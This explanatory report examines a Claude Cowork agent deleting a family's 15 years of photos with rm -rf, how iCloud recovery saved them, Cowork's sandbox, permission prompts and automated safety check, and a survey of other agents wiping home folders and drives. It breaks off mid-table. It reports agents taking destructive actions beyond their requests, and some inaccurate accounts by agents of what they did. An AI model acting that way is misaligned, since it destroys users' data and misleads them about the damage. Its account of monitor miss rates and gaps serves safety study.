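Dragging a file to the Trash on a Mac moves the file without erasing it. The owner can restore it with "Put Back" until someone empties the Trash. Apple also removes iCloud Drive files from the Trash after 30 days, whatever the user's settings.

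The rm command skips this step. Its manual page, *RM(1)*, describes its purpose as "remove directory entries". A directory entry links a file's name to its contents on the disk. Without it, the file disappears from its folder, programs can no longer open it by name, and the file system can normally reuse the space.

The manual lists an option for undeleting files, -W, but it works only in a "union" file system, where one folder is layered over another and deleting a file may only hide the copy underneath. It cannot recover a folder deleted from an ordinary desktop.

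### iCloud Drive

A Mac's desktop is in iCloud only if the user turns on "Desktop & Documents Folders", an option listed in Apple's *Set up iCloud Drive on all your devices*. The files in those two folders then move to iCloud Drive, and the Mac and Apple's servers keep their copies identical. Davidov's wife probably had this option on, since the photos came back from iCloud Drive after a session spent organizing the desktop. But the photos could also have been in an iCloud Drive folder outside the desktop, and Davidov's quoted posts don't give their location.

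Apple's *Add your Desktop and Documents files to iCloud Drive* warns that syncing includes deletions, so iCloud worked as designed and could not distinguish a mistaken deletion from an intended one.

Sync protects a family's files if their laptop is stolen or breaks, because the files are still on the servers. A backup also protects against mistakes, because it is a separate copy that doesn't change when someone changes or deletes the original.

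People easily confuse the two. In the comments on MacMost's *Recover Deleted iCloud Drive Files*, an old tip for Mac users, a reader named Don asked how to back up files in iCloud. Someone replied that having them there "IS a kind of backup", because they existed both online and on the Mac, and advised him to think of "local" and "cloud" as a single location. Don was still uneasy and cited the old adage "If it's only in one place, it's not backed up."

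The reply was right about a broken Mac, but Don had the better argument about deletion. If the Mac and the cloud behave as a single location, one command can delete the files from both. IASME, a British cybersecurity organization, similarly warns that storing data in the cloud doesn't guarantee a backup, because many services sync changes immediately.

iCloud has another setting that could have affected Davidov's search. With "Optimize Mac Storage" on, a Mac can remove the contents of some files to save space and leave only their names and other details. The Eclectic Light Company's *How iCloud Drive works in macOS Sonoma* (2024) calls these "dataless" files. They look normal, but their contents are only on Apple's servers until someone opens them and the Mac downloads them again. Fifteen years of camera pictures take up a lot of space, so some of the Davidovs' photos may have been in this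 state. Nobody has reported whether the setting was on.

### Time Machine and local snapshots

Davidov's wife had not set up Time Machine, which would have been the simplest protection. According to Apple's *Back up your files with Time Machine on Mac*, it makes hourly, daily and weekly backups, normally on a separate disk. If that disk had been connected, the latest copy of the folder would have been about an hour old, and deleting the original would not have changed it.

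Dataless files would have been an exception. The Eclectic Light Company's *How Time Machine backs up iCloud Drive in Sonoma* (2024) explains that Time Machine copies iCloud Drive files only if their contents are on the Mac when the backup runs. A family could have Time Machine on and still have no backup of its older pictures.

Time Machine also makes local snapshots. A snapshot records the state of a file system at one moment, so the Mac can later restore the file system to that state. The Mac creates a snapshot almost instantly because it copies only the file system's records, not the files' contents. From then on, it doesn't reuse any storage that the snapshot needs.

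The Eclectic Light Company's *Take control of snapshots* (2026) illustrates this with a file that takes up four blocks of storage when the Mac makes a snapshot. When the owner edits the file, the Mac writes the changes to two new blocks but keeps the two they replace. If the owner then deletes the file, the Mac can reuse the two new blocks, but it keeps the original four until the snapshot is deleted.

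If a snapshot had included the Davidovs' photos, rm -rf would have removed the folder from the desktop without erasing the pictures. Davidov could have opened the snapshot with the Mac's built-in Disk Utility and copied the folder out. He could also have restored the whole disk to its earlier state, but that would have undone every other change made since.

Apple's *About Time Machine local snapshots* describes these snapshots as part of Time Machine, which saves one about every hour and keeps it for 24 hours, or less if the disk runs short of space. Time Machine also keeps a snapshot from the last successful backup until it needs the space, and saves one before installing a macOS update. Turning off automatic backups deletes the local snapshots within minutes. Since his wife didn't use Time Machine, Davidov probably had no recent snapshot to return to. Every recent Mac also has a snapshot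 of the operating system, but it contains no personal files.

A user can also make a snapshot by typing `tmutil localsnapshot` in the terminal, even when Time Machine is off. The snapshot covers the part of the disk that holds personal files. Davidov could have made one before starting Cowork, though few of the office workers Anthropic was targeting would have known the command.

Even then, a snapshot preserves only what is on the disk, so it can't supply the contents of dataless files. It is also on the same disk as the originals, so a disk fault can destroy both. The Eclectic Light Company's *Why all the snapshots?* (2025) therefore recommends snapshots as an addition to backups on separate storage, "not a substitute" for them.

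### Disk-recovery software

Recovery software has a good reputation mostly because of hard disks, which store data on spinning magnetic platters. When someone deletes a file from a hard disk, the file system marks its space as free but leaves the contents in place until it needs the space, which can take days, weeks or months. Until then, a program can scan the disk block by block and piece the files together. The Eclectic Light Company's *Better security means less recoverability* (2025) calls the results "surprisingly good".

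Recent Macs use solid-state drives (SSDs), which store data in memory chips. An SSD has to erase a used block before writing to it again. Erasing is slow, so the drive erases blocks ahead of time once they are no longer in use. The Mac uses a command called Trim to identify those blocks to the drive. All of Apple's internal SSDs support Trim, according to The Eclectic Light Company's *Why and how to check your SSDs Trim correctly* (2026). Trim makes the drive faster, but it also means the contents of deleted files soon disappear.

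The Mac sends the Trim command at an uncertain time after the deletion, and the drive erases the blocks during its next maintenance. The Mac is known to send the command at startup, so The Eclectic Light Company considers deleted files most likely gone for good if the computer has since restarted. Nobody has reported whether Davidov restarted his wife's Mac, or which model it was.

The photos weren't in the Trash because Claude deleted them through the terminal. But if Davidov's wife had put the folder in the Trash and emptied it, recovery software would have faced the same problem with the SSD. NDTV was therefore wrong to report that bypassing the Trash made the photos "immediately invisible to typical recovery tools".

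The scan may also have failed because some photos were dataless files, meaning the Mac had already removed their contents from the disk to save space. The software could not have found those contents, however quickly Davidov ran it.

Encryption probably wasn't the main obstacle here, though it can make recovery even harder because the drive's contents can't be read without the key. According to Apple's *Data Protection overview*, Macs with Apple's own processors normally use one key for a whole volume (a section of the disk) rather than one for each file. Deleting a folder doesn't destroy that key, but erasing the entire Mac with Apple's reset feature does, and the files can then be restored only from a backup.

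### Recently Deleted

After a file is deleted from iCloud Drive, Apple keeps it on its servers for 30 days but doesn't show it in the ordinary folders. Davidov could therefore see that iCloud had synced the deletion and reasonably conclude that the photos were gone, even though Apple still had them.

Apple's *Recover deleted files on iCloud.com* describes two ways to recover such files through a web browser. For files deleted from iCloud Drive, the user opens iCloud Drive, clicks "Recently Deleted" in the sidebar, which may be hidden, and chooses either individual files or "Recover All". For files deleted from other apps, the user opens "Data Recovery" and then "Restore Files". The restored files return to their previous folders. On an iPhone or iPad, the Files app also has a Recently Deleted folder.

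Davidov mentioned only "a feature in iCloud", which could be either of these. Recently Deleted seems more likely, since the photos were in an ordinary iCloud Drive folder.

Apple's instructions cover files deleted on the website or on any device with iCloud Drive turned on, but they don't mention the terminal. Davidov's case is evidence that iCloud's file recovery also works after rm -rf. This makes sense because the command removed the files from the Mac but not from Apple's servers. MacMost had also found that the website could restore files after the owner emptied the Mac's Trash.

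The files are lost for good if the 30 days run out or if the user permanently removes them sooner. According to Apple's *Permanently remove deleted files on iCloud.com*, a user can remove them immediately. Someone short of iCloud storage might well do this without checking what was in the list.

The feature also isn't a full backup, because it restores only deleted files. If a script had damaged or overwritten the photos, iCloud could have synced the bad versions and left nothing in Recently Deleted. The Eclectic Light Company's *Backing up iCloud, iCloud recovery and document versions* (2023) lists access to older versions as one reason to back up iCloud files separately.

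### What the recovery depended on

Apple could return the photos only because the folder was on a desktop that synced to iCloud Drive. Otherwise, with no Time Machine backup and nothing left for recovery software to find, the family would have had to collect whatever copies remained on old memory cards or with friends and relatives.

A musician described a similar loss in the Apple support forum post *Two days ago, 5 years of work deleted from duplicate "documents" folder*. The lost solo albums had been in a folder called "documents" that apparently wasn't the one iCloud recognized. The Data Recovery page showed no missing files, and Apple support offered no solution. A folder's name therefore doesn't prove that it is syncing, and the owner should look for the files on iCloud.com before relying on it.

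The photos also had to have finished uploading. Files sync only when the Mac is online and the account has enough storage. If the files averaged 5 megabytes, the almost 27,000 that Bennett reported would total about 135 gigabytes, which can take days to upload over a slow connection. If the agent had deleted the folder before the upload finished, Apple could have returned only the files already on its servers. Pictures just copied from the camera would have been the most likely to be lost.

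Finally, someone had to notice the loss before the files expired from Apple's servers, 30 days after deletion. The AI Incident Database dates the incident 7 February 2026, which would put the deadline at about 9 March.

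## Why did the permission request and the virtual machine not protect the photos?

The virtual machine kept Cowork away from everything on the Mac except the folders the user had connected, and the photos were in one of those folders. The permission request was about temporary Office files. Either Cowork deleted the photos without asking, or Davidov's approval covered more than he understood. No published evidence shows which happened.

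### The virtual machine

In early 2026, Cowork ran its commands inside a simulated computer on the user's Mac. Shortly after launch, Willison had Claude Code reverse-engineer the app and learned that the app used Apple's virtualization software to start a custom Linux system. In March, Pluto Security, a company that studies the security of AI tools, examined the system in more detail and found that it ran Ubuntu 22.04, a common version of Linux, with four processor cores and 4 gigabytes of memory. Each session had its own user account with a random name, and the app wiped the session's disk every time the machine started.

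The virtual machine is a good place to run commands that might go wrong. A program inside it can access only the simulated disk, and the next start restores a fresh copy of anything the program destroys there. In Cowork, even Claude Code's rm -rf on "~" would have affected only the home folder of a temporary Linux user, and at worst the damage to the Mac would have been limited to the connected folders.

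An agent in a virtual machine can't organize the user's desktop without access to its files, so the app shares the user's folders with it. In Pluto Security's logs, Cowork asked for access to the desktop, the user approved, and the app mounted /Users/username/Desktop on the Mac as mnt/Desktop in the Linux system. Mounting a folder makes the same files available at both locations, without copying them. A command that deletes mnt/Desktop/photos inside the virtual machine therefore deletes the photos on the Mac.

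Cowork already worked this way before the incident. The first command in Willison's launch-day session searched a folder called /sessions/zealous-bold-ramanujan/mnt/blog-drafts, which was Willison's real drafts folder under its Linux name. On the same day, Felix Rieseberg, who worked on Cowork at Anthropic, told Hacker News readers that commands ran in a full virtual machine "with only user-selected folders mounted in". That was accurate, but this restriction only limited which folders the agent could reach and did not protect the files in them.

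According to Anthropic's documentation for a version of Claude Desktop that companies manage themselves, administrators can share a folder as read-only, which lets the agent open files but not change them. In a folder shared for reading and writing, the agent can change any file that the user's own account can change. Read-only sharing would have saved the photos, but it would also have prevented the agent from organizing the folder, which requires moving files.

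Pluto Security also found that a setting named "tengu_destructive_command_warning" was off inside the virtual machine. The researchers took this to mean that the agent would give no warning before running commands such as rm. That is sensible on a disposable disk, where there is nothing to lose and warnings would be a nuisance. The researchers pointed out that the exception is the mounted folders, which hold the user's own files. The setting may have been different in February, since Anthropic can change such settings from its servers without updating the app.

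Most of the other protections Pluto Security described restricted network access. Programs in the virtual machine couldn't open ordinary internet connections, and their traffic had to pass through a filter that allowed only approved sites. These measures make it harder for an attacker to steal a family's photos, but they don't stop an agent from deleting them by mistake.

### What Davidov approved

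Bennett quotes Davidov as saying that Cowork asked "permission to delete temp office files". The dev.ua article says, slightly more precisely, that Cowork asked to delete objects it had identified as temporary Office files. Davidov had to trust the agent's identification.

A person who clicks "Allow" may be approving a purpose, a command or a list of files, and these give very different protection.

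"Delete the temporary Office files" is a purpose. Anyone can understand it, but it leaves the agent to decide which files fit the description.

Approving a command fixes the text that the computer will run, but the effect also depends on the files on the computer. The command `rm -rf photos`, which deletes the folder `photos` and everything in it, looks the same whether the folder is empty or holds 27,000 files. If the agent has put its instructions into a script, the permission request might show only the script's name.

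A list of files in the permission request determines what will be deleted, as long as the software builds the list from what is on the disk and deletes only those items. A list of fifteen years of pictures would be too long to read, but the file count at the top would be enough to warn the user.

The reports support only the first of these. Bennett, dev.ua and NDTV all say what kind of file the request covered, but none mentions a command or a file name. Davidov may have been summarizing a prompt that contained more. A screenshot of Willison's January Cowork session shows a panel with the full search command, which few office workers could read, and a plain-English description, "Find draft files modified in the last 90 days". If the deletion request had a similar layout, Davidov could have had the command in front of him and still reasonably based his decision on the description.

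Cowork may have deleted the photos in a separate step without asking. If it didn't, the approval may have applied to deletion in general, or to a whole script that removed the Office files and then some folders. Cowork would then technically have had permission, although Davidov didn't know he was giving it.

It is also unclear what enforced the request. An app can block a command until the user clicks a button, or the model can be instructed to ask before deleting things, with nothing to stop it from going ahead without asking. The second arrangement depends on the model recognizing that an action is worth asking about. Claude's message in Landymore's article suggests that it took the photo folder for an empty one. If so, it could easily have seen the last step as removing a leftover folder and seen no need to ask.

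### How people answer permission prompts

Even a permission request with the right information works only if the user reads it. Anthropic has published detailed figures on this for Claude Code, but there are no comparable figures for Cowork.

Anthropic's engineering article *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users accept 93% of permission prompts. By August 2026, the figure was 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*. Most of the commands are harmless, and even a perfectly attentive user would approve nearly all of them, so a high rate doesn't prove carelessness. Anthropic acknowledged this but argued that the rate was still too high for people to be reviewing each command.

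A controlled experiment reported in the August article is better evidence. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company, and the testers knew only that they were taking part in a coding study. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a plainly dangerous command, which never ran, and recorded whether the tester allowed it. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused. About 17% refused early in a session, but only about 5% did after 50 or more prompts.

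The testers were working in a test environment with none of their own files at stake, and might have been more careful at home. Anthropic was also arguing for a product that asks fewer questions. But the size of the effect is hard to explain away, and the testers were used to reading commands, an advantage most Cowork users lack.

Many programmers also turn off the permission prompts. Anthropic found that 62% of Claude Code users had at some point bypassed the prompts or chosen "don't ask again" for shell commands, and that a quarter of interactive sessions began with the prompts bypassed.

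Users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents for whole tasks. Some of those users must simply have preferred a different approach, but the rejections suggest that people engage more with a proposal they can understand and judge than with a single command.

Approval fatigue is real, but it may not have mattered much in Davidov's case. Deleting temporary Office files is a sensible part of tidying a desktop, so even a careful reader would probably have approved the request. In Anthropic's experiment, the danger was visible in the permission request, whereas nothing in the accounts of Davidov's request suggests that it mentioned the photos.

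### Watching the agent work

In February, Anthropic told users in its safety advice that they shouldn't expect to validate every command. Under the heading "Monitor tasks, not just commands", it advised them to look for unexpected patterns, such as Claude opening files they hadn't mentioned or the task growing beyond the request, and to stop the task if something felt off. The same advice is still on Anthropic's page today.

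On launch day, Willison objected to related advice that users monitor Claude for "suspicious actions that may indicate prompt injection". He thought it was unfair to ask this of people who aren't programmers. Anthropic had built Cowork for people who don't know what Claude's normal actions look like, so they can't recognize suspicious ones.

Willison was writing about attacks, in which a user can notice something foreign. An agent's own mistake is harder to spot. Davidov had asked Cowork to organize the whole desktop, so he had reason to expect it to open, move or rename the photo folder. None of Anthropic's warning signs would have appeared until the photos were gone. Stopping the task then would not have helped, because interrupting rm doesn't restore the files it has already deleted.

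The advice also fits poorly with how Anthropic sells the product. In its current guide for new users, Anthropic says they can describe an outcome, "step away, and come back to finished work". A user who steps away isn't monitoring the task. Anthropic does recommend staying close to tasks that involve important files, but a user who thinks they are just tidying up may not realize that this applies to them.

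### When deletion protection appeared

Under Anthropic's current rule for Cowork, called deletion protection, the user must select "Allow" in a permission prompt before Claude can permanently delete any files.

An archived copy of the safety page from 10 February 2026, a few days after the incident became public, contains no such rule. It lists two safety measures against attackers, training the model to refuse malicious instructions and scanning outside content for hidden ones. The page still describes Cowork as a Mac product, although the Windows version came out that day, so the wording was probably already in place when Cowork deleted the photos.

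The page did warn that Claude could "read, write, and permanently delete" files in folders it could access. It recommended using a dedicated working folder and backing up anything important. The Davidovs needed this advice, but Anthropic had put it under the heading "Protecting yourself from malicious attackers", where someone worried about accidental damage would have little reason to look.

Some kind of permission prompt already existed at the time of the incident, since Davidov answered one. TestingCatalog's *Anthropic debuts Cowork agent to automate your desktop work* also reported in January that the assistant would ask permission before significant actions "such as deleting files". The evidence therefore doesn't support the conclusion that Anthropic added deletion protection because of the incident. Anthropic may have turned the model's usual behavior into a firm rule after February,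 or it may have written down a rule that the app already followed.

Anthropic's *Release notes* (2026) don't give the date either. They list Cowork's launch, its scheduled tasks, its arrival on phones and many smaller changes up to 12 November, but have no entry for deletion protection. The rule entered the published safety advice at some point between 10 February and November.

### How Cowork works now

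Anthropic has changed what the virtual machine does twice since the incident. Anthropic's *Claude Cowork desktop architecture overview*, a guide for company administrators, describes a design in which the part of Cowork that talks to the model and reads and writes files in connected folders runs directly on the user's computer, under the app's permission rules. Shell commands and any code that Claude writes still run in a Linux virtual machine. When Anthropic wrote the guide, organizations that had joined during the research preview were still waiting to move to this design.

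On 7 July 2026, Anthropic began a beta that ran Cowork sessions on its own servers instead of the user's computer, and new tasks for individual subscribers have run there since 6 October. Each session gets a temporary environment that can't reach the user's home network, and Anthropic removes it when the session ends. When a task needs a file from the user's computer, Claude requests it through the desktop app, which checks the request against the permissions the user has set.

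This protects the computer from Claude's code about as well as the old arrangement did, but Claude can still delete files in a connected folder. Anthropic now acknowledges this gap: "Isolation limits where Claude's code runs. It doesn't limit what Claude reads or does."

Users can also choose how often Cowork consults them. There are three modes:

| Mode | What happens before an action that needs approval |
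|---|---|
| Manual | The user allows or denies it |
| Auto | An automated check lets it run or blocks it |
| Skip | It runs without a question or a check |

Auto has been rolling out as the default on most plans since late October, while Enterprise customers start in Manual. If the check blocks an action, Claude looks for a safer way to finish the job or asks the user. Anthropic warns that the check "can miss risky actions" and suggests Manual for work with real consequences, including work on important files.

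Deletion protection is supposed to apply on top of these modes, but it is unclear whether it does in Skip. Anthropic lists no exception for Skip when it describes deletion protection. However, its description of Skip names only one case in which Claude still asks, and that case concerns tools for outside services that the user has marked "Always ask". Until Anthropic explains this, it would be unwise to count on a deletion prompt in Skip.

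Deletion protection explicitly excludes computer use, a feature released in March 2026 that lets Claude operate the screen with clicks and keystrokes. Claude has to ask before using each application, but once it has permission it can open, change or delete files even outside the connected folders. A file that Claude deletes in the Mac's file browser normally goes to the Trash, where it can be restored, whereas rm bypasses the Trash. Some other applications also delete files permanently.

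### What the automated check misses

The check in Auto mode is a language model. According to Anthropic's explanation of how it works in Claude Code, a quick first pass either allows a proposed action or flags it, leaning toward flagging. If the action is flagged, a slower second pass reasons about the same material and makes the final decision.

The check receives the user's messages and the commands that Claude is about to run, but not Claude's own comments or the output of earlier commands. Anthropic removed the comments so that the agent's arguments couldn't lead the check to a bad decision, and the output so that hidden instructions in a file or web page couldn't reach it. As a result, the check would have to judge `rm -rf photos` without an earlier listing that showed thousands of pictures in the folder.

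The check can still treat the command as suspect, because the user never asked for it. Under Anthropic's rule, anything the agent decides on its own counts as unauthorized until the user approves it. In one case from the company's internal log, an employee asked Claude to "clean up old branches", meaning old parallel versions of some code, and the agent deleted branches on the shared server when the employee may have meant only the local ones. The check should block this because the request was vague and the deletion was permanent. Deleting files with rm -rf after a request to "organize my desktop" is much the same situation.

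Anthropic tested the check on 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what an employee wanted. The check missed about nine of them, or 17%. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be between 9% and 30%. The check wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by employees.

In most of the misses that the researchers examined, the check identified the action as dangerous but assumed, without verifying, that the user's consent covered it. Davidov had approved a deletion a little earlier in the same session, and a check that made this mistake could have treated that approval as covering the photos.

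Later results are better, though they measure different things and don't form a trend. In the experiment with 1,053 testers, the check blocked 937 of the dangerous commands, or 89%. Human testers had approved 800 of those, and they stopped only 6 of the commands that the check missed. Neither the check nor the testers stopped the remaining 110, roughly one in ten. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions. After Anthropic strengthened the check in response, its miss rate on these attacks fell from 12% to 7%. Anthropic cautions that the attacks were more malicious than anything Claude would do unprompted, so 7% isn't an estimate for everyday use.

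Anthropic also looked at real Claude Code sessions from May and June that its safety systems had flagged. It found serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of those in Auto mode. This fits the experiment but is weaker evidence, because users chose their own mode and those who chose Manual may have been doing riskier work.

None of these figures comes from Cowork, and one reason not to apply them to it is that Claude Code skips the check for ordinary edits to files inside the project folder. It does so because programmers keep a history of their code and can review or undo the changes, but a family's desktop has no such history. Anthropic's descriptions of Cowork also differ on how much the check covers. According to the safety page, Claude reviews "each action" in Auto mode, but according to the guide for new users, the mode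 applies to outside services, browsers and "some Cowork actions like fetching websites". These descriptions leave it unclear whether the check covers moving or deleting a local file.

### Would today's rules have stopped this deletion?

Running rm -rf on a full folder permanently deletes it, so Cowork probably should have had to stop and wait for someone to select "Allow", if its protections work as Anthropic describes them and the deletion happened as Claude described it.

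The cloud design may help too. Claude's scripts now run on Anthropic's servers, while the photos would be on the Mac, so deleting them should require a request through the desktop app, where the permission rules apply. In February, the script ran in a virtual machine with the folder already mounted, so one line of code was enough to delete the photos. But Anthropic hasn't published the details of how a script on its servers changes a local folder, so this is only a reasonable guess.

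A prompt would have saved the photos only if it had shown Davidov that the folder wasn't empty. Claude had mistaken it for an empty folder. If the model writes the text of the request, it might ask to remove an empty leftover folder, and most people would agree to that as readily as Davidov agreed to delete the Office files. If the app counts the files itself and reports that the folder "photos" contains 27,000 items, hardly anyone would agree. Anthropic says that a prompt appears, but not what it contains. The company has already dealt with a similar problem in Claude Code, where the automated check now receives a report on the state of the project before a command that could throw away unsaved changes to code. It has announced nothing comparable for ordinary folders.

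It also matters how long an approval lasts. According to Anthropic, the user must select "Allow" before Claude can "perform deletion tasks", but that approval could cover one file, one command or everything until the end of the session. If it covers the whole session, Davidov's approval to delete the Office files would also have covered the photos, and the result today would be the same as in February.

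Anthropic promises that Cowork will ask before permanently deleting files, but doesn't say whether overwriting a file counts. The rule might therefore not cover a renaming script like the Cursor user's, which can destroy pictures by overwriting them, without a deletion command.

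## How often do AI agents delete data by mistake?

No company has published the figures needed to answer this. Since July 2025, users have reported at least a dozen serious losses involving agents from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Cursor, but the companies don't say how many tasks their agents carried out in that time. OpenAI's safety tests come closest to a measurement, and its newer models mostly do better on them. But the tests are too small to detect a failure that happens once in 100,000 tasks, and many people could still lose files at that rate.

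### How the commands went wrong

Several of these cases had similar outcomes, and Docker called them "the same story with different file paths". The mistakes in the commands differed, though, so a safeguard against one would often miss another.

Three of the commands went wrong because they included "~", the symbol for the user's home folder. In December 2025, Claude Code added it to a list of three project folders while cleaning up packages in an old code repository, according to the user's original post, copied to another site as *Claude CLI deleted my entire home directory! Wiped my whole mac*. In issue 12637, the bug report from November 2025, Claude Code was trying to remove a folder actually named "~" but didn't put quotation marks around the name, which would have made the shell take it literally. In *Cursor AI Executes Destructive Command ('rm -rf ~') During Development Session*,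 a Mac user described asking Cursor for help with a web demo. The request didn't call for deleting anything, but the agent ran `rm -rf ~ && ls -la`, which deletes the home folder and then lists the contents of the current one.

Software could catch all three by searching the command for "~", but that search would have missed the losses that OpenAI investigated in July 2026. Willison (2026) quoted Thibault Sottiaux, who leads OpenAI's programming agent Codex, on "a handful of reports" that GPT-5.6 had unexpectedly deleted files. The shell stores the location of the home folder in HOME, a variable (a named value that commands can use). Sottiaux said that in the most common pattern, the model tried to point HOME at a temporary folder and then deleted the real home folder by mistake. The text of a command such as `rm -rf "$HOME"` doesn't show which of the two folders it will delete. These users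 had mostly given Codex full access to the computer, with no sandbox to confine it and no automated review of its commands.

Techzine's *OpenAI explains why GPT-5.6 Sol deletes files* gets the explanation slightly wrong by reporting that the model had cleared the variable. The damage came from deleting the folder, since clearing a variable doesn't delete any files.

A mix-up over variables may also have led Claude to delete the developer Sebastien Guillemot's 700-gigabyte home folder. Borecraft's *Claude nukes a developer's 700 GB home directory while testing deletion safeguards* attributes the deletion to a "variable collision", which normally means that a script used one name for two things, so one value replaced the other. Before the deletion, Anthropic's safety system had switched the session from the more capable Fable 5 to Claude Opus 4.8. 0dev's *Claude Downgrade Bug Deletes Developer's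 700GB Home Directory* attributes the faulty script to this switch, whereas Borecraft wrote only that the switch may have contributed. Both are brief second-hand accounts, so the cause is uncertain.

The CyberSec Guru, a security blog, described a similar loss involving Claude Code running Fable 5. The agent was supposed to clear an application's cache, the temporary files that a program can recreate, but a mistake in a command's quotation marks made it delete far more. The user, Udaya Kumar P L, directs a project in Bengaluru that preserves old inscriptions in 3D. The blog cites issue 82165 in Claude Code's public bug list as the detailed account.

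The shell uses quotation marks to determine where a name begins and ends. Notebookcheck, a technology site, traced Codex's wiping of a Windows drive to a quoting error. The script used PowerShell, the newer of Windows' two command languages, to pass a deletion command to the older one. It put a backslash before the quotation marks, where PowerShell requires a backtick. The older command line read the stray backslash as the top level of the current drive, so the command in effect became `rmdir /s /q \`.

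On Windows, unlike on a Mac, rmdir can delete a folder that still has files in it. The /s option makes it delete the contents too, and /q turns off the confirmation prompt. A person or model that switches between the two systems can easily overlook this difference and delete files by mistake.

Google's Antigravity, a programming tool with built-in agents, ran the same Windows command on 27 November 2025. It was supposed to clear a project's cache, but the command, `rmdir /s /q d:\`, targeted the whole D drive. The user, known publicly as Tassos M, described the loss on Reddit, and the AI Incident Database's *Google Antigravity Reportedly Deleted User's Entire D: Drive While Clearing Project Cache* (2026) links to the post. The Register's *Google Antigravity vibe-codes user's entire drive out of existence* (2025) called it the latest example of a "troubling trend". In *CRITICAL BUG*, a post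 on Google's developer forum, another user reported that Antigravity had wiped a C drive, which normally contains Windows.

Saw_Moe reported a smaller loss on the same forum, in *Claude deleted my one week work!* The agent was trying to delete one conflicting folder named "[id]" but deleted the whole web application around it. Claude blamed a deletion command that "went rogue" after running for more than 16 minutes. The command, `rd /s /q`, deletes the folder whose name follows it, but Claude's message quoted it without a folder name and so left out the detail most likely to explain the loss.

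A participant in *Critical Data Loss Issue in Codex App for Windows*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, reported that Codex was working in a folder called 00_DRAFTS when it moved up one level and deleted every folder whose name began with 0. A wildcard such as `0*`, which matches every name beginning with 0, could explain this, but that is a guess.

The Ubuntu loss of October 2025 may also have involved a wildcard. According to Docker's summary of issue 10077, the developer Mike Wolak reported that Claude Code had run `rm -rf` starting from the root of the file system. Since rm normally refuses to delete the root itself, a wildcard in the command may have matched the folders inside it. The log contained thousands of "Permission denied" messages because Linux protected its system folders, which can be restored by reinstalling. Wolak's own files had no such protection, and Docker reports that all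 of them were deleted. Wolak had not turned off the permission prompts.

Of these cases, the August 2026 one involving Claude Opus 5 most resembles what Claude told Davidov. dev.ua's *Sorry, typo* reports that a Reddit user asked for a routine backup of a Windows computer. The agent was using a Unix-style shell, which writes the home folder as /c/Users/harih/ instead of C:\Users\harih\. It mistook the unfamiliar path for the remains of a failed backup and deleted it with `rm -rf`. The command named exactly the folder the agent meant to delete, with no stray symbol or misplaced quotation mark, but the agent was wrong about what that folder was. It had seen one folder under two names, as in the invented example of "photos" and "Photos".

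Gemini CLI, Google's agent for the terminal, lost a user's files in July 2025. Anuraag Gupta, a product lead at the security company Cyware, had asked it only to move some files, according to a Mashable report reposted in Slashdot's *Google Gemini Deletes User's Files*. The AI Incident Database cites a report that the agent "hallucinated" a series of file operations, treating steps as completed when they weren't. On some systems, moving a file to a folder that doesn't exist gives the file the folder's name instead, so each file moved there can overwrite the one before, as in the Cursor user's bulk renaming.

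### What the users got back

The Mac user from December 2025 was still trying to find out whether the files could be recovered when they wrote the post. Docker later reported that they could not be, because the SSD had already erased the freed space. Tassos M said that recovery had largely failed, and the Codex user in OpenAI's forum had no backup for tens of projects. The Cursor user lost only some files because macOS blocked part of the deletion. macOS protects its own system files and restricts which programs can open certain personal folders.

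People did better when a company had another copy of their data. In March 2026, Claude Code deleted 2.5 years of records from Alexey Grigorev's DataTalks.Club, along with the snapshots meant as backups. Tom's Hardware reported that Amazon's support staff helped restore the data within about a day. The customers of Replit and PocketOS also recovered their databases, and Davidov recovered his photos from Apple. This is a small and uneven sample, but people did better in these cases because the agents could delete only what the user's account could reach, and the companies kept some copies that the account could not reach.

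Incident catalogues can miss these recoveries. The OECD's *AI Coding Assistant Accidentally Deletes 2.5 Years of Website Data*, an entry with an AI-generated summary, describes Grigorev's data as lost and does not mention that Amazon restored it. Anyone counting permanent losses from such entries would overcount them.

In the message quoted in *CRITICAL BUG*, the Antigravity agent recommended recovery software, preferably run from an external USB drive. This was sound advice, because installing a program on the damaged drive could overwrite the deleted files. But the agent also called the damage "irreparable" in the same message, which might have persuaded a less persistent user not to try recovering them.

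### Why the cases don't give a rate

The number of public stories depends on how many tasks agents carry out, how often a task ends in a wrongful deletion, and how many of the victims post about it:

stories = tasks × deletion rate × share of victims who post

We can't work out how often AI agents delete data by mistake from a rough count of the stories about it, because we don't know how many tasks agents perform or what share of victims post about their losses.

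The number of public stories about deleted data doesn't show how often an agent makes this mistake, because it also depends on how many tasks the agent completes. Suppose one agent wrongly deletes something important in one of every 100,000 tasks and completes 10 million tasks. It causes 100 losses, and if one victim in ten posts about it, the public sees ten stories. A second agent that makes the mistake in one of every 10,000 tasks, but completes only a million, would also cause 100 losses and lead to ten stories, even though it is ten times as likely to delete something important in any given task.

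The example also shows that a low rate can still mean many losses. Someone who gives an agent five tasks a day, 250 days a year, gives it 1,250 tasks a year. At one loss per 100,000 tasks, that person has about a 1.2% chance of a loss in a year, which many people would accept. But a million people working this way would have about 12,500 losses a year.

Dramatic losses are much more likely than small ones to become public. According to Docker, the post about the wiped Mac passed 1,500 upvotes within hours. A person who loses three old invoices has less to post about and may not notice for months. Public reports could also overstate how often agents delete data, because hardly anyone has checked these stories independently and some posters may have misunderstood what happened. But I expect unreported losses to far outnumber mistaken reports.

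Counting entries in the AI Incident Database doesn't show how often agents delete data by mistake. Its editors created the Antigravity entry on 28 March 2026, four months after the drive was wiped, so a rise in entries may only reflect when the editors got to them. Atherton's review of February to April includes seven failures of agents and workflow software, but those are only the ones the editors found and accepted. The cases can't be used to rank the companies either. Claude Code appears often, but an agent with many users will produce many stories even if it is relatively safe.

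Even with complete records, the rate would depend on which tasks were counted. An agent that only reads and summarizes documents has little opportunity to delete anything. Most of the users above had asked for housekeeping, such as clearing a cache, tidying old code or making a backup. The rate for jobs like these is the one that matters to someone in Davidov's position, and it is probably well above the average for all tasks.

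### What OpenAI's tests measure

Tests avoid the missing denominator, because the tester knows how many tasks the agent attempted. OpenAI publishes results in its system cards, the documents on safety that accompany new models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) compares Astra, released in September, with GPT-5.6 Sol:

| Behavior | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
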